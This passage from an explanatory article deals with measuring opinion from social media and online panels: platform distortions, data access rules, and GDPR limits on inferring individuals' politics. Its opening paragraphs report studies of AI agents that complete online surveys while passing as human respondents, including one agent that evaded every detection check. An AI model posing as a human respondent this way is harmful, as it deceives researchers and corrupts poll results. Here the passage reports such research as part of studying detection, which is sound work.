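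Random selection gives much better protection because nobody can sign up a thousand agents for a panel that invites people at random from a list of addresses. A genuine member could still have an AI answer for them. Opt-in panels depend on screening, and the choice of screen greatly affects how many respondents remain. Of the 11,114 respondents in a November 2024 Pew Research Center opt-in survey, 9,151 passed trap questions, 5,745 passed a commercial prescreening system and 3,977 matched a voter file.

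Cost may also have kept the number of agents low. Zhang and colleagues found only one agent that evaded every test they gave it, and it cost $6.23 to run per survey, which paid $1. But in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026), Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues ran agents on their own hardware with no usage fees, and these were competitive with commercial ones. All nine agents they tested failed at least one check, and written answers were the best way to tell them from people. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that existing methods identified agent-completed surveys at close to chance, though a new method did better.

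Online polls are therefore vulnerable, but the people running them can check identities, plant trap questions and withhold payment, which a researcher who downloads posts can't do.

### Changes in ranking, moderation and membership

A platform can also alter a time series even when no accounts are fake. In the examples below, nobody changes their mind. Each example begins with 1,000 supporters and 1,000 opponents of a policy who post once each, so measured support starts at 50%.

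| Change | What the researcher counts | Measured support afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking algorithm shows opponents' posts to twice as many people | Likes, at the same rate per view | 33% |
| Moderators delete 200 abusive posts by opponents | Posts | 56% |
| 400 supporters move to another platform | Posts | 38% |

A ranking change affects likes and shares immediately, and may later affect the posts themselves if people write more of whatever gets attention. 404 Media's *LinkedIn Introduces a 'Seems Like AI Slop' Button* reports that LinkedIn has added a button for flagging posts that seem like "AI slop". If LinkedIn uses these flags to show such posts to fewer people, reactions will shift towards authors who write without AI.

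The date of collection also affects the data. If moderators take months to delete abusive posts, a researcher who downloads a whole year of posts in December will find most of January's abusive posts gone but most of November's still there. In the example where opponents write the abuse, opposition will seem to rise during the year. Older posts, however, tend to have more likes because they have had longer to collect them. In the LinkedIn data, posts from one week in February 2026 had nearly 40% less engagement than those from an average week, and posts from June 2025 had 13% to 23% more. Wu and colleagues adjusted for this before comparing periods.

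Suspensions remove accounts as well as posts. Alizadeh and colleagues created 48 test accounts on X and had assistants post AI-written tweets from them. X suspended 21 of the accounts, mostly after they became public. Suspensions like these can reduce the number of bots in the data, but they may also remove real people with new or unusual accounts.

Following the same users over time keeps newcomers from changing the sample, but it doesn't correct for people who leave. Their silence looks the same whether they have lost interest or moved to a rival platform. If the people who leave share a political leaning, the remaining sample shifts the other way. Combining data from several platforms recovers some of them, but people who post on more than one may be counted twice.

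### Who can collect the data

Twitter, now X, gave academics free access to its full archive until 2023, when it began charging. A subscription for up to a million posts a month then cost $5,000 a month, so the 3 million tweets that Cerina and Duch collected for their 2020 estimates would have cost about $15,000. X's terms also forbid scraping (copying posts from the website automatically). Buyers can still search by keyword and date, but high prices favour small samples and make studies harder to repeat and check.

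Reddit also restricted free access in 2023, including to Pushshift, the archive where La Cava and colleagues got their data. Researchers can still study whole communities where they have permission or an existing archive, but Reddit users are mostly anonymous, so their posts rarely provide a sample that can be weighted by age or district. Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024 and offers approved researchers the Meta Content Library, which they search inside a controlled system. The library covers public content, so it misses what people say in private groups or to their friends.

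Researchers can also get data under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give vetted researchers access to data for studying the systemic risks these platforms create, including harm to civic discourse and elections. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply through national regulators for data that isn't public. Article 40 also covers public data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to it.

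Article 40 could in principle give researchers a random sample of accounts that includes people who read but never post, which no keyword search can provide. Researchers could then measure how posters differ from other users in age, location or reading habits, though still not in opinion. The research has to be about systemic risk. A project on how ranking distorts political debate clearly fits, but one that only measures support for a congestion charge probably doesn't.

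Data donation does not require the platform's permission. Researchers can invite people from a probability sample to take part, but so few donate their data that the final sample may no longer be representative.

Researchers can get around some of these limits by using language models that browse the web. In the tests by Alizadeh and colleagues, GPT-4o and o3 never refused to look up an X account, though new posts usually took 24 to 48 hours to become available to the models. Researchers can use this method to study a list of known users, but not to sample everyone who posted about a subject, and they don't control which posts the model reads.

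### Inferring a named person's politics

Researchers who have access to a post may still not be allowed to use it to infer how its author votes. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts data revealing political opinions in a special category, alongside data on health and religion, and prohibits their use unless an exception applies. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this category includes information that reveals a sensitive trait only indirectly. An inferred vote is therefore likely to count, even if none of the posts behind it mention politics. The rules apply to researchers based in the EU, wherever the people they study live.

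One exception is explicit consent, and another covers data that people have "manifestly made public". The second fits someone who posts that they are voting for the Greens much better than someone whose vote a model has guessed from posts about other topics. The GDPR also allows scientific research that has a basis in EU or national law, if the researchers use safeguards such as collecting no more data than they need and replacing names with codes. The research this allows in practice depends partly on the country.

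Platform terms can be stricter than the law. X's developer policy has long barred users of its data from inferring an individual's political affiliation or beliefs, while allowing aggregate analysis that stores no personal data. A method that creates a survey row for each user, including an inferred vote, is hard to reconcile with that policy.

Alizadeh and colleagues took their participants' account names and stated politics from a 2018 survey. They argue that they did not need new consent because the posts were public, the risk was minimal and the models only predicted answers the participants had already given. As a sensible precaution, the owner of the original data ran the models and gave the other authors only coded usernames. They also argue that AI companies had already trained models on the same accounts. This argument is weaker, since one use without permission does not justify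 another, and few people in 2018 could have expected a chatbot to profile them from a username.

The case for such research is still substantial. A ban on inferring traits would prevent researchers from weighting posters to match the population, leaving them with cruder and more biased estimates. Published district totals don't expose anyone. Campaigns and advertisers have strong reasons to profile voters whatever academics do, and independent researchers can show how accurate those profiles are and which people they misclassify. Alizadeh and colleagues recommend that AI companies restrict profiling in public products but keep it available to verified researchers.

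The main danger is the list of named people and their probable votes that researchers compile before they calculate any totals. A government could use it to find its critics, and an employer could act on a wrong guess. People who know that programs are reading their posts for political views may also post less or hide what they think, which would make the data worse for everyone. The AAPOR report by Rothschild and colleagues says that consent, disclosure and data protection must take account of what AI can infer and how others might reuse those inferences.

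For MRP, researchers need each person's type and opinion but not their name, so they can run an open-weight model on their own computers and delete the usernames once it has labelled the posts. Without the usernames, however, they can't check the labels against later survey answers or remove people who have since deleted their accounts. If a smaller group consented to having their names kept, researchers could check the labels against that group's answers without keeping named records of everyone else's political opinions.
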